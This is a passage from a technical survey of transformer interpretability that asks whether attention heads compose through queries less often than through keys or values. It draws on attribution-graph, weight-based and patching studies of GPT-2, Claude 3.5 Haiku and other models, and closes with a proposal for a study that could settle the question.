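Ameisen and colleagues reported this limitation and said it made the graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from "Sally" in the prompt to "Sally" in the output, but it contains nothing about "Aunt", the word that led the model to attend to the earlier "Sally". Older methods could explain this step in a two-layer model.

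The omission is harder to notice when the rest of the graph looks sensible. When the 18-layer model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N, the graph explains the remaining letters well but shows almost no influence from the word "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly on attention.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

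Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a remedy. It uses the fact that an attention score is bilinear in the streams at the destination and the source:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer. This is a network that rewrites the stream as a sum of a few active features, a constant and an error.
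2. Put this sum into the formula for the attention score, once for the destination and once for the source.
3. Multiply out, which gives one term for every pair of a feature at the destination and a feature at the source.
4. Rank the pairs by size and read off which ones raised or lowered the score.

If feature $f$ has direction $v_f$ and activity $a_f(i)$ at position $i$, the result is

$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s_{ij} = \sum_f \sum_g a_f(i)\, a_g(j)\; v_f^\top W_{QK}\, v_g \;+\; (\text{terms with the constant or the error})$$

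Suppose the destination token has an "opposite" feature with an activity of 2, the source token has an "adjective" feature with an activity of 1.5, and the QK matrix connects them with a weight of 1. The pair then adds 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3 to the attention score. If each token has 100 active features, there are 10,000 pairs for a single head and those two tokens, so ranking the pairs by their contribution matters.

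The pairs explain one head's score, but a large model has many heads, most of which are irrelevant to a given edge. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate how much of each edge every head carries, which they call its head loading. For an edge from feature $g$ at source $j$ to feature $t$ at destination $i$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

$$a_g(j)\, a_t(i)\,\bigl(v_t^\top W^h_{OV}\, v_g\bigr)\, A^h_{ij}$$

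A researcher can then pick an edge, find the heads with the largest loadings, and look up the feature pairs behind their scores.

This works only if an edge spans a single layer. At each layer, a path can go through any one of the heads or skip them all. In a model with 12 heads per layer, that makes 13⁵ = 371,293 paths across five layers, before counting positions. Features in the residual stream at every layer break these paths into single steps. But effects through MLPs are then no longer linear, so the graph may hold only for the prompt being studied.

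The pairs also explain the score of one source at a time, but the softmax output depends only on the differences between sources' scores. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the pairs at every source, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that kept attention away from a competing source. *Every Component Is a Lookup* addresses this by measuring the standard deviation of a component's contribution across the sources, which is unaffected by any shift common to all of them.

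The feature pairs split an attention score by content, whereas the four-term expansion splits it by which component wrote each part of the residual stream, so identifying Q-composition from feature pairs takes a further step. A large term with "opposite" on the query side shows that this feature contributed strongly to the score. The feature could come from the token at the destination, an MLP or an earlier head, and only the last of these is Q-composition. The graph can be used to distinguish them by following the edges into the query-side feature and checking which heads carried them. In the published examples, Kamath and colleagues mostly did this for keys.

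### Query-side features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The clearest effect of a query-side feature is in the prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* (French for "The opposite of 'small' is"), which Haiku completes with "grand". A limited set of heads turns features for "small" into features for "large", and "opposite" features on the query side help direct these heads to "petit". When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features, the model began to predict "petit" itself and synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

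They did not trace "opposite" to an earlier head, but the word order implies one, because "contraire" comes before "petit" and a head can attend to "petit" only from that position or a later one. This case is therefore "content only".

In the Aunt Sally prompt, the traced connection runs through the key, as in the standard induction circuit. Earlier heads write at the first "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the queries of later heads match names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from the key inputs of roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, the model switched to generic aunt names. They needed fewer than half as many heads when they held the attention of all the others fixed, probably because those heads could then no longer compensate. The query in this example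 needs only the current token, "Aunt".

This changes with a longer name. If the aunt is called Mary Sue and the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary", the score has two separate sources. The "Mary" feature at the destination matches the "token after Mary" feature at "Sue", and the "name of aunt or uncle" feature appears at both positions, which also adds to the score. The token "Mary" is not enough to identify her as an aunt, so an earlier head must have moved that information from the preceding word, "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues described this case, with composition on both the query and key sides, for induction heads that match more than one token.

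Multiple-choice questions also combine the two. When Haiku is asked for the year World War II ended, it attends to the option with 1945. The key at that option contains a "correct answer" feature, and the query contains a feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. A constant part of the query also favours correct answers on any prompt. Moving the "correct answer" feature to another option changed the model's choice, which tests the key. The prompt ends with an opening bracket, so the query-side feature must draw on earlier text, but Kamath and colleagues did not trace it. They could not fully trace the "correct answer" feature because error terms obscured its inputs.

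The most thorough experiment on a query involves no Q-composition. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when the question says red. Some heads, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, attend from the color word to "banana" when the color is right for a banana, and discordance heads do so when it is wrong. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' query inputs reversed both patterns and flipped the answer to "No". The query gets its color from the word at the destination, so no earlier head has to supply it.

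The same heads also check sums, and in that task the query does depend on earlier text. For "18+5=23", they attend from "23" to the 5, using a query-side feature for numbers that are five apart. That feature depends on 18 as well as 23, so an earlier head must have moved information about the 18 to the "23" position, where an MLP probably combined the two numbers. This would be Q-composition by the indirect route, but no experiment tested it.

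In one case, a later Anthropic study, *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), traced one side of the match back to a head, and that side was again the key. *HeadVis* presents a tool for examining single heads on many texts. One of Haiku's heads tends to link places that do not belong together. In 98% of 185 sentences that listed four cities from a country and one foreign city, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

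In a text about a trip to Zambia, this head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". The key at "a" contained a Zambian feature, which an earlier head had copied from the name of a Zambian nonprofit. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

| Prompt | What the query contains | Did an experiment change it? | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
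| Opposite of "petit" | "opposite" | yes | an earlier head, not identified |
| Aunt Mary Sue | "name of aunt or uncle" | no | an earlier head, not identified |
| Multiple choice | "about to answer a multiple-choice question" | no | an earlier head, not identified |
| 18+5=23 | "numbers five apart" | no | an earlier head, probably through an MLP |
| Color of a banana | "yellow" or "red" | yes | the token itself |
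| Trip to Zambia | "Ivory Coast" | yes, by changing the word | the token itself |

In the first four rows, the last column is based on the causal mask and the meaning of the features. Researchers label features by looking at examples, so a label such as "opposite" may be somewhat wrong. Even so, it is hard to see how a query could contain this information unless an earlier head supplied it.

### Tools that include attention

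Few researchers could use the attention extension at first. In a 2025 review from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues counted more than 7,000 attribution graphs made on the public website Neuronpedia, but reported that no one had yet reproduced the extension on an open model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used circuit-tracer, an open-source library for these graphs, and still held attention fixed. It states that the calculated effects omit any influence on attention patterns.

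Neuronpedia now offers attribution graphs that include attention for one open model, Qwen3-1.7B. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, a team at Fudan University replaced the attention layers as well as the MLPs. Each attention node has a list of the query-side and key-side features that determine where it attends.

The nodes are heads trained by a method called low-rank sparse attention, not the model's own heads. The method trains many new, simpler heads to imitate an attention layer. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) had tried it on a two-layer transformer and recovered the induction circuit but little else of interest, which the paper attributes to the model's limited abilities. If such a graph shows an earlier node supplying another node's query, that is Q-composition between the trained heads,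 and confirming it in the original model takes a separate experiment.

Other methods avoid replacement parts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* uses a single run of the model, without patching, to identify the components that cause a head's attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits a query into a part for an item's place in a list, a part for the word itself and a remainder, then calculates the attention scores each produces. The remainder shows how much of the score the known features don't explain. This helps identify what a query contains, but not which head put it there.

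### When a function is spread over several heads

The new heads in these tools are a response to attention superposition, the hypothesis that a model can spread one attentional function over several heads, each of which also takes part in others. Suppose three heads divide their attention among three sources like this:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
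| Head B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Head C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A + B − C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Although no head attends only to source 1, the layer as a whole copies from source 1 alone if A and B write the same information along some direction and C writes its opposite. Examining head A would show a vague pattern. Patching an earlier head into A's query would change part of this function, along with part of every other function that A serves. It would then be true that the earlier head composes with A, but this would not describe anything the model does as a unit.

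The main evidence is statistical. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained 100,000 features to imitate attention layers in an 18-layer model. Each feature could combine the heads' attention patterns using its own weights, including negative ones. When they restricted every feature to one head, they needed about two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features made less sense. The result was similar across layers, where one set of features for layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate sets.

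Jermyn and colleagues described these results as preliminary and the single-head comparison as a moderate update towards superposition. Features that combine heads would also do better if several heads redundantly did the same job, in which case each head would still be interpretable. A year later, Luger and colleagues still had no confirmed example from a real language model of a function that is unclear in each head but clear in a group of heads.

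In either case, head-to-head claims are hard to make when many heads are involved. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) built attribution graphs for GPT-2 and found that, on one example, more than forty heads were needed to account for 80% of the effects. After further training that pushed most attention weights to zero, five heads were enough. On average, the retrained model needed 3.4 times fewer heads to reach 90%. Ordinary training seems to spread work over more heads than a task requires, though the retrained model may also have learned a different solution.

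### One head, several jobs

A single head can also have unrelated functions. Luger and colleagues found that one head in Haiku, known from earlier work for measuring the width of a line of text, attends from one line break to the previous one, from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from the last three digits of a year to the initial 1. The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for these three functions.

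Such a head takes part in composition only for some of its functions. It relies on character-counting heads in the previous layer when it measures a line. To link the parts of a year, it matches "776" with "1", which are just the tokens at the two positions. Testing the head only on years would therefore miss the composition.

Other heads have related functions, but the first task studied gives too narrow a picture of them. The head that picks the correct option in multiple-choice questions had no such questions among the texts that activated it most. It generally attends to content the model has marked as relevant and is about to mention, as in a dialogue or a list of labelled examples. The query-side features differ completely between these settings, so an earlier head that supplies the query for multiple-choice questions might contribute nothing in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues suspect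 that this is still a single function, but they cannot yet describe it exactly.

They conclude that a head's behaviour on general text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. Most evidence for Q-composition comes from narrow tasks. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is an exception, because McDougall and colleagues studied it on web text as well as on the name task.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

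If heads are the wrong units, one can look for better ones in the weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) did this for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its method splits each weight matrix into a sum of subcomponents, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. The subcomponents are trained so that as few as possible are needed on any input. It must be possible to remove the rest in any combination, even the most damaging one, without changing the model's output.

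Splitting the query and key matrices in this way also splits the QK matrix. For head $h$,

$$W^h_{QK} = \sum_{c,\,c'} v_{Q,c}\,\bigl(u^{h\,\top}_{Q,c}\; u^h_{K,c'}\bigr)\, v_{K,c'}^\top$$

Query subcomponent $c$ reads the direction $v_{Q,c}$ at the destination, and key subcomponent $c'$ reads $v_{K,c'}$ at the source. The number in brackets is how strongly the two interact in that head. The directions they read are the same for every head in the layer, so one pair can affect attention in several heads at once. Because the model uses rotary encoding, how strongly a pair interacts also depends on the distance between source and destination.

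In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues examined most closely, most query and key subcomponents have weight in every head. Attention to the previous token is the clearest example. The usual measure identifies one head as responsible, although that head puts only about 60% of its attention on the previous token. One query subcomponent, active on almost every token, interacts with a similar key subcomponent most strongly at short distances. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had been attending to them.

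Such an always-active query needs no information from earlier heads, and it is enough for some tasks. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" partly by using this general previous-token attention to copy a female attribute from "princess" to "lost". All the information specific to the prompt is in the value.

Closing a bracket is different. Given "< u , v", the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to ">". In the second of the three attention layers that carry information about "<" to "v", the query comes partly from the output of the first:

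1. The earlier layer attends from "v" back to "<", partly through the general previous-token query, and writes information about the bracket at "v".
2. In the next layer, two query subcomponents at "v" match key subcomponents at "<" that respond to opening brackets and similar marks. Both queries draw on the first MLP, and one also draws on the earlier attention layer's output.
3. The layer copies more information about the bracket to "v", which helps the model choose ">" over other closing marks.

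This is the only example here in which a feature-like method traced part of a query back to earlier attention. It links two layers rather than two heads, because the subcomponents span multiple heads. A subcomponent that is active in markup and code generally contributes most, and one that is active while an angle bracket is open contributes less. So the query seems to depend more on the kind of text than on the open bracket.

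The evidence for the link comes from gradients, which saturation can distort, and no experiment changed only the query. Removing the earlier layer's attention output at "v" lowered the probability of ">" to 0.015, and removing the next layer's lowered it to 0.02. Both layers are therefore necessary, but either could also act by other routes.

A less demanding test would not have shown that the earlier layer matters. Bushnaq and colleagues reduced the model to the 158 subcomponents in their graph for this prompt, then deleted the earlier layer's attention output. With all subcomponents outside the graph switched off, the probability of ">" stayed at about 1. When they switched those subcomponents on in the most damaging combination, it fell to 0.021, close to the full model's 0.015.

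## Is query-composition in fact less common than key- or value-composition?

"Less common" can mean that researchers report Q-composition less often, that it occurs less often in models, or that it affects a model's output less when it occurs. Any of these could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

When comparing reports of each type of composition, the number of studies that tested for it matters as much as the number that found it. Suppose ten studies test for K-composition and eight find it, while two test for Q-composition and both find it. K-composition then has four times as many reports, even though every study that tested for Q-composition found it.

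Measuring how often models use each type of composition would require counting connections in the models themselves, with the same threshold for queries, keys and values, on tasks chosen without any one of the three in mind. Importance would need a separate test, because a model with many weak query connections and a few strong key connections would use Q-composition more often than K-composition but depend on it less. That test would involve removing everything that earlier heads contribute to the queries, then doing the same for keys and for values, and comparing how much performance drops in each case.

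### What well-known studies tested and reported

The table covers twelve studies of how heads work together. The middle column lists the inputs that each study examined separately, by whatever method.

| Study and model | Inputs examined separately | Composition reported |
|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, two-layer model | queries, keys, values | K |
| Hoogland and colleagues, two-layer model | keys | K |
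| Song and colleagues, two-layer model | keys | K |
| Brinkmann and colleagues, six-layer model | none | K |
| Adhikari, two-layer model | queries, keys, values | Q, V and some K |
| Docstring circuit, four-layer model | none | Q, K and V, by inference |
| *Interpretability in the Wild*, GPT-2 small | queries, keys, values, but not at every head | Q, K and V |
| McDougall and colleagues, GPT-2 small | queries, keys | Q |
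| Tang and colleagues, small encoder-decoder | queries, keys | Q and K |
| Prakash and colleagues, Llama-7B | queries, values | Q and V |
| Gao and Gao, Qwen3-4B | queries, among others | Q and K |
| Kamath and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku | queries, keys | K |

Ten of the twelve studies report K-composition, seven report Q-composition and four report V-composition. V-composition probably comes last because many studies describe one head copying what another has moved without calling this V-composition. Q-composition does not look rare here, but the selection is not random, because studies that test queries and find no Q-composition seldom become well known for that result.

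Eight studies examined queries separately, and six of those found Q-composition. In the other two, Elhage and colleagues used a faulty measure for queries, and Kamath and colleagues found out what some queries contain but did not trace it to particular heads.

The first four studies in the table report K-composition alone, and none tested Q-composition soundly. Hoogland and colleagues define composition scores for all three inputs but plot only those for keys. Brinkmann and colleagues studied a model whose later heads they describe as searching for what the previous head found. They report that a weight analysis of those later layers was intractable because heads can also compose through the MLPs. All four studies used models with six layers or fewer, so they provide little evidence about large language models.

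Much of the impression that K-composition dominates comes from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models, so counting each model separately gives 34 examples of K-composition from one paper. But none of these models could have used pointer arithmetic.

The fairest comparison within a single study comes from the name-picking circuit, where the same researchers patched queries, keys and values with the same method. They found effects in one of three tests on queries, both tests on keys and the only reported test on values. This slightly favours keys and values, but it is only six tests on one task. The circuit's main path has one important connection of each type.

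### Counting connections in automatically discovered circuits

Methods such as ACDC and edge attribution patching could provide larger counts. When they separate a head's inputs, each connection they find into a head leads to its query, key or value. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, with three possible connections per pair. If a circuit's connections were chosen at random from these, about a third would lead into queries.

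That baseline changes in models where several heads share their keys and values. Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct has 14 sets of queries in each layer, but only two sets of keys and two of values, so queries are 14 of the 18 inputs, or 78%. If 60% of a circuit's connections led into queries, that share would be below the chance rate in this model but nearly twice the chance rate in GPT-2 small.

Counts also depend on the prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared the circuits that ACDC found on different bands of inputs. Some connections appeared in every band. Of those that appeared only in particular bands, 75% to 93% were attention edges, counting all types together. When ACDC can remove many connections with little effect, small changes to the input can alter which ones it keeps. A circuit with twenty query connections might therefore have ten or thirty on slightly different prompts.

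By one rough count, more than half of the connections in the circuit for completing a range of years lead into the queries of middle-layer heads. But the original study connected all the earlier layers to these heads as a block, so this share partly reflects how the researchers drew the circuit.

Newer methods could produce better counts. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) takes the difference between two possible answers as it appears in a later head's keys, translates it back into a direction in the residual stream, and calculates the fraction of the signal along that direction that each earlier component supplied. It does the same for queries and values. These connections are worth including because, as the paper points out, a head may hardly affect the output directly and still be critical because it shapes a later head's query or key.

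*Every Component Is a Lookup* ranks earlier heads in a similar way. Over 100 prompts from the name task, the S-inhibition heads had a median rank of 1 among the heads that contribute to the name movers' queries, but 10 among those that contribute to the name movers' keys. A search of keys alone would typically have placed the best-known case of Q-composition behind nine other heads. However, both methods only compare sources of the same input, so neither shows by itself whether a head depends more on its query or its key.

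### What the weights suggest

The broadest comparison of the three inputs comes from weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured the overlap between what each head in GPT-2 small can write and what each later head can read, using the projection kernel. They then asked how far the overlaps depart from those of random subspaces, which they approximate with the normal distribution

$$\mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{d_{\text{head}}^2}{d},\; \frac{2\,d_{\text{head}}^2\,(d-d_{\text{head}})^2}{d^2(d-1)(d+2)}\right)$$

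where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. For GPT-2 small this gives a mean of 5.33 and a standard deviation of only 0.11.

They measured the departure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. They calculated it for all 16 ways of pairing one head's query, key, value or output matrix with another head's. The divergence was large when an output matrix was paired with a later head's query, key or value matrix. It was small for pairings that don't directly pass information between heads, such as one head's value matrix with another's output matrix.

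So training has shaped how heads' outputs line up with later queries, as it has for keys and values. This counts against the idea that GPT-2 small leaves the query route unused, but it does not show which route the model uses most. A large divergence from the random baseline can mean that overlaps are bigger than chance or that they are smaller, as they would be if training had kept heads' outputs away from later queries.

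The random baseline has a very narrow spread. An overlap of 6 is six standard deviations above the random mean, so almost any structure in the weights will stand out. Yamagiwa and colleagues warn that even the pairing closest to the baseline has a visibly different spread, and that significance tests against the baseline may not directly measure how types of pairing differ. They would prefer a baseline built from the model's own weight matrices.

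In their search for hubs of Q-composition, they matched each earlier head with the later head whose query subspace overlaps most with the earlier head's output, and added the size of that overlap to the later head's score. In GPT-2 small, the copy-suppression head, 10.7, scored highest. It is known to take in the name movers' output through its query. In BLOOM-560M, head 17.9 scored highest. It is also labeled a negative name mover, a head that lowers the logit of the name it attends to. A second negative name mover, 19.15, came fourth.

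Judging by weights alone, the same type of head is thus a major receiver of query connections in two different models. The score favours late heads, because more heads come before them, and it shows only that these heads could read what earlier heads write. Still, the result suggests that the Q-composition McDougall and colleagues found is not unique to GPT-2 small. Some of the largest query overlaps in GPT-2 small also run from name mover 10.0 to backup name mover 11.2 and from head 10.7 to a similar head, 11.10.

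The input with the highest hub score differs between the two models. In GPT-2 small, the highest scores for receiving through queries, keys and values were 161, 141 and 228. In BLOOM-560M, they were 340, 373 and 262.

The older composition score would be a poor basis for any such comparison. Yamagiwa and colleagues rewrote GPT-2 small's weights in an equivalent form that leaves the model's output unchanged, and checked how many of the 20 strongest connections stayed in the top 20:

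| Measure | Queries | Keys | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition score | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Projection kernel | 19 | 20 | 18 |

A researcher who counted only the connections that the composition score ranks highly in both forms would find eleven for values and one for queries, but would learn nothing about the model.

### How much each kind matters

Few experiments compare the effects of the query, key and value inputs in the same model, and their results differ. The query mattered most in Adhikari's two-layer model, the key affected the output more than the query did in the study of injected concepts, and values probably mattered most in Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments.

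These results come from different tasks and use different definitions of the key part, so they cannot be combined into a ranking. They do show that Q-composition is not always weak.

For queries in particular, having more connections may also not mean having stronger ones. Tang and colleagues traced both the query and the key of their output head back to the encoder. They could find the key's source by keeping one head at a time, but several encoder heads each supplied part of the information for the query. Counting connections would therefore give the query more of them, while testing heads one at a time would make each look less important. This is only one small model, but it is rare for the same researchers to trace both a query and a key back through the same network.

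### Why a model might favour keys

A head may not need output from earlier heads to form its query. The destination token is already in the residual stream, and an MLP can add facts about it without moving information between positions. This is enough for many heads, including ordinary induction heads, the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that check the color of a banana, and those behind the general previous-token attention that Bushnaq and colleagues found.

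The argument fails where the current token is uninformative. This token is "to" in the name task, an arrow in the sentence-labelling task, and ":param" in the docstring task. The token alone does not determine which name or label the head should choose. Such positions are common in ordinary text, since every preposition and article is one, but nobody knows how often a model needs specific information from earlier text at these positions.

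Keys are also a more efficient place to store facts that many later positions need. Xu's study offers some indirect support. Besides names, it tested completing a range of years, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which person lives in which city. On all three of these tasks, removing the previous-token heads from OLMoE 1B-7B did more damage than removing any other group of heads. Previous-token heads are the usual source of K-composition, but Xu removed whole heads, so their output could have reached later queries or values instead.

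Query-based and key-based induction both require a shift by one position, so the need for this shift in the later head does not show that query-based induction is harder to learn. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes both mechanisms, each of which uses one match between identical tokens and one between neighbouring positions.

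The two versions therefore require the same matches in the opposite order. The first head copies a token in the key-based version and a position in the query-based one. Models with rotary encoding have no position vector to copy, but in GPT-2 this comparison gives no reason to expect either version to be much harder to learn. The key-based version may still work better when the current token has appeared several times before.

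Ji-An and colleagues also describe a form of query-based induction that might not need position vectors. It comes from a psychological model of how people recall lists of words, the contextual maintenance and retrieval model. This model keeps a context vector that changes slowly as words arrive:

$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta\, t_i^{\text{IN}}$$

Here $t_i^{\text{IN}}$ is the input from the latest word, $\beta$ sets its weight, and $\rho$ keeps the vector at a constant length, so older words fade. When a word comes up again, the model retrieves the context in which it occurred before. The model then uses the updated context to search for other words that occurred in similar contexts, and the best matches are words that came soon after the first occurrence.

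In a transformer, the retrieval corresponds to a duplicate-token head, and the search corresponds to a later head whose query contains the result. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that deeper transformers might build up such a context in the residual stream, but they don't explore this. Earlier heads would also have to write the context at the source positions, so the keys would depend on composition too.

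Their measurements do not show that real models work this way. They fitted the memory model to the average attention scores of heads in 12 models, including GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen-7B and Llama 3-8B. For the top 20 induction heads, the mean squared error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a Gaussian curve with the same number of parameters. The scores record how strongly a head attends at each distance from the earlier copy, and a key-based induction head would also attend most to the token just after that copy. Many of the heads that fit well are in models with rotary encoding, where standard pointer arithmetic cannot work.

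Even a firm finding that models do induction through keys would cover only one use of composition.

### Why a model might favour queries

Because of the causal mask, the query at the end of a text can draw on all of it, while a key can draw only on the text up to its own position, which is about half of it on average. Anything that becomes clear late, such as what the question is, can affect attention to early tokens only through the query.

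This argument is strong when the prompt ends with the question, as it does in most of the known cases. It is weaker when the question comes first, because the model can then work out which items qualify as it reads them and store the result in their keys. The "correct answer" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku's keys on multiple-choice questions is an example.

If this explanation is right, moving the question from the end of a prompt to the beginning should replace some Q-composition with K-composition. How often models use Q-composition would then depend on how people arrange their texts, and a benchmark that always puts the question last would overstate how common it is.

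Shared keys and values are another reason to expect Q-composition in many recent models. In Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, for example, seven heads share one set of keys, so changing a key affects the attention scores of all seven. A signal that redirects only one of them has to go through that head's query. One might therefore expect more Q-composition in these models than in GPT-2 small, where each head has its own keys. Gao and Gao found it in Qwen3-4B, but a single case does not show that sharing caused it. A controlled comparison would need two models that differ only in whether their heads share keys and values.

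Many heads are also inactive much of the time. Xu reports that in models with about a billion active parameters, 43% to 78% of heads attend mainly to the first token. If every text starts with the same special token, that token's key never changes, because the causal mask prevents it from depending on later tokens. For such a head to become active, either its query has to change or another token's key has to match the query better. The repetition signal in Qwen3-4B works partly by turning the readers' queries away from the first token. It is unknown how many other heads rely on earlier heads for this and how many respond only to the current token.

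### Q-composition under other names

Some researchers describe an earlier head changing a later head's query without calling it Q-composition, so a search for the term will miss their work. S-inhibition heads, for example, are named for what they do to the repeated name, though Merullo and colleagues later called inhibition heads a canonical example of query composition. Prakash and colleagues use the term "position transmitter" and, in later work on stories, "lookback". Studies of list processing use "filter head", a term for the head that receives the query, not for whatever supplied it.

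Brinkmann and colleagues call their heads "deduction heads" and classify them as examples of K-composition. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the query that depends on an open bracket as part of a "compositional pathway" through two attention layers. Adhikari writes in the abstract that the two-layer model composes mainly through "query-key interactions", a phrase that groups the largest of the three measured effects, on the query, with the smallest, on the key.

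Labels can also inflate the number of Q-composition cases. Ji-An and colleagues describe their memory model as resembling a Q-composition induction head, so a reader could easily count the heads that fit the model as examples of Q-composition. K- and V-composition also go unnamed, as when a study says that one head "marks" a token or "passes on" a word.

Fewer cases of K-composition are probably missed this way, because it is part of the textbook explanation of induction heads. Anyone who finds an induction head knows the term, whether or not they have tested the keys. No equally familiar pattern brings Q-composition to mind. A fair count of the literature would have to classify each circuit by what its experiments changed, not by what the paper calls it.

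### A census that could settle the question

A decisive study would first train several models that are identical except for how they encode position: one with learned position vectors, one with rotary encoding, and one with no position signal besides the causal mask. Each version would need several random seeds, because models with the same architecture can learn different circuits. A second set of models would vary whether heads share keys and values. The study would then test whether the results hold in large pretrained models.

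The tasks should not favour any one input. Each task would have two versions, one with the question before the material and one with it after. The altered prompts would change the question in some runs and the facts in others. The study would also sample random positions in ordinary text, because nearly all known cases involve the last token of a prompt. Variety matters because when Xu tested four tasks in three models, no two of the twelve combinations had both the same most important group of heads and a similar effect size.

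For each combination of task and model, the measurements could proceed as follows:

1. Replace everything that all earlier heads contribute to one head's query, then do the same for its key and its value. GPT-2 small has 132 heads after the first layer, so this takes 396 tests. It catches signals that are spread over many heads.
2. Patch queries and keys together as well as separately, in case either alone is enough to hold the attention in place.
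3. For the inputs that matter, estimate the effect of each earlier head, with the softmax recomputed to correct for saturation. Record direct effects separately from those that pass through an MLP.
4. Check the estimates with exact patching, including a random sample of connections that scored low.

The random sample in the last step shows how many connections the estimates miss for each input. Suppose the estimates pick out 200 query connections and 400 key connections in GPT-2 small, all of them real, and exact patching of a sample of the rest shows that 3% of the remaining query connections are real but only 1% of the remaining key connections. With 9,504 possible connections of each type, that adds about 279 query connections and 91 key connections. The totals become 479 and 491, which are nearly equal, although the estimates alone gave twice as many key connections as query connections.

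The study would also need controls for damage unrelated to the chosen connection. When Xu removed five heads from OLMo 1B, its accuracy at continuing sequences fell by 81 points. Removing five random heads from the same layers lowered it by 57.5 points on average, so most of the damage was not specific to the heads under study.

An exhaustive check is feasible for a small model. GPT-2 small has 28,512 possible connections between heads, so testing every one on 100 prompts takes about 2.9 million patched runs per task. Larger models would need sampling.

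The results should include both the number of connections above a fixed threshold and the total effect through each input, because a few strong connections can outweigh many weak ones. If queries still had fewer connections in both prompt orders after correcting for missed ones, query-composition would be less common in the models themselves. If the difference appeared only with rotary encoding, the position signal would be the likely cause. If the difference reversed when the question moved to another place in the prompt, much of what researchers have seen so far would reflect their choice of prompts.
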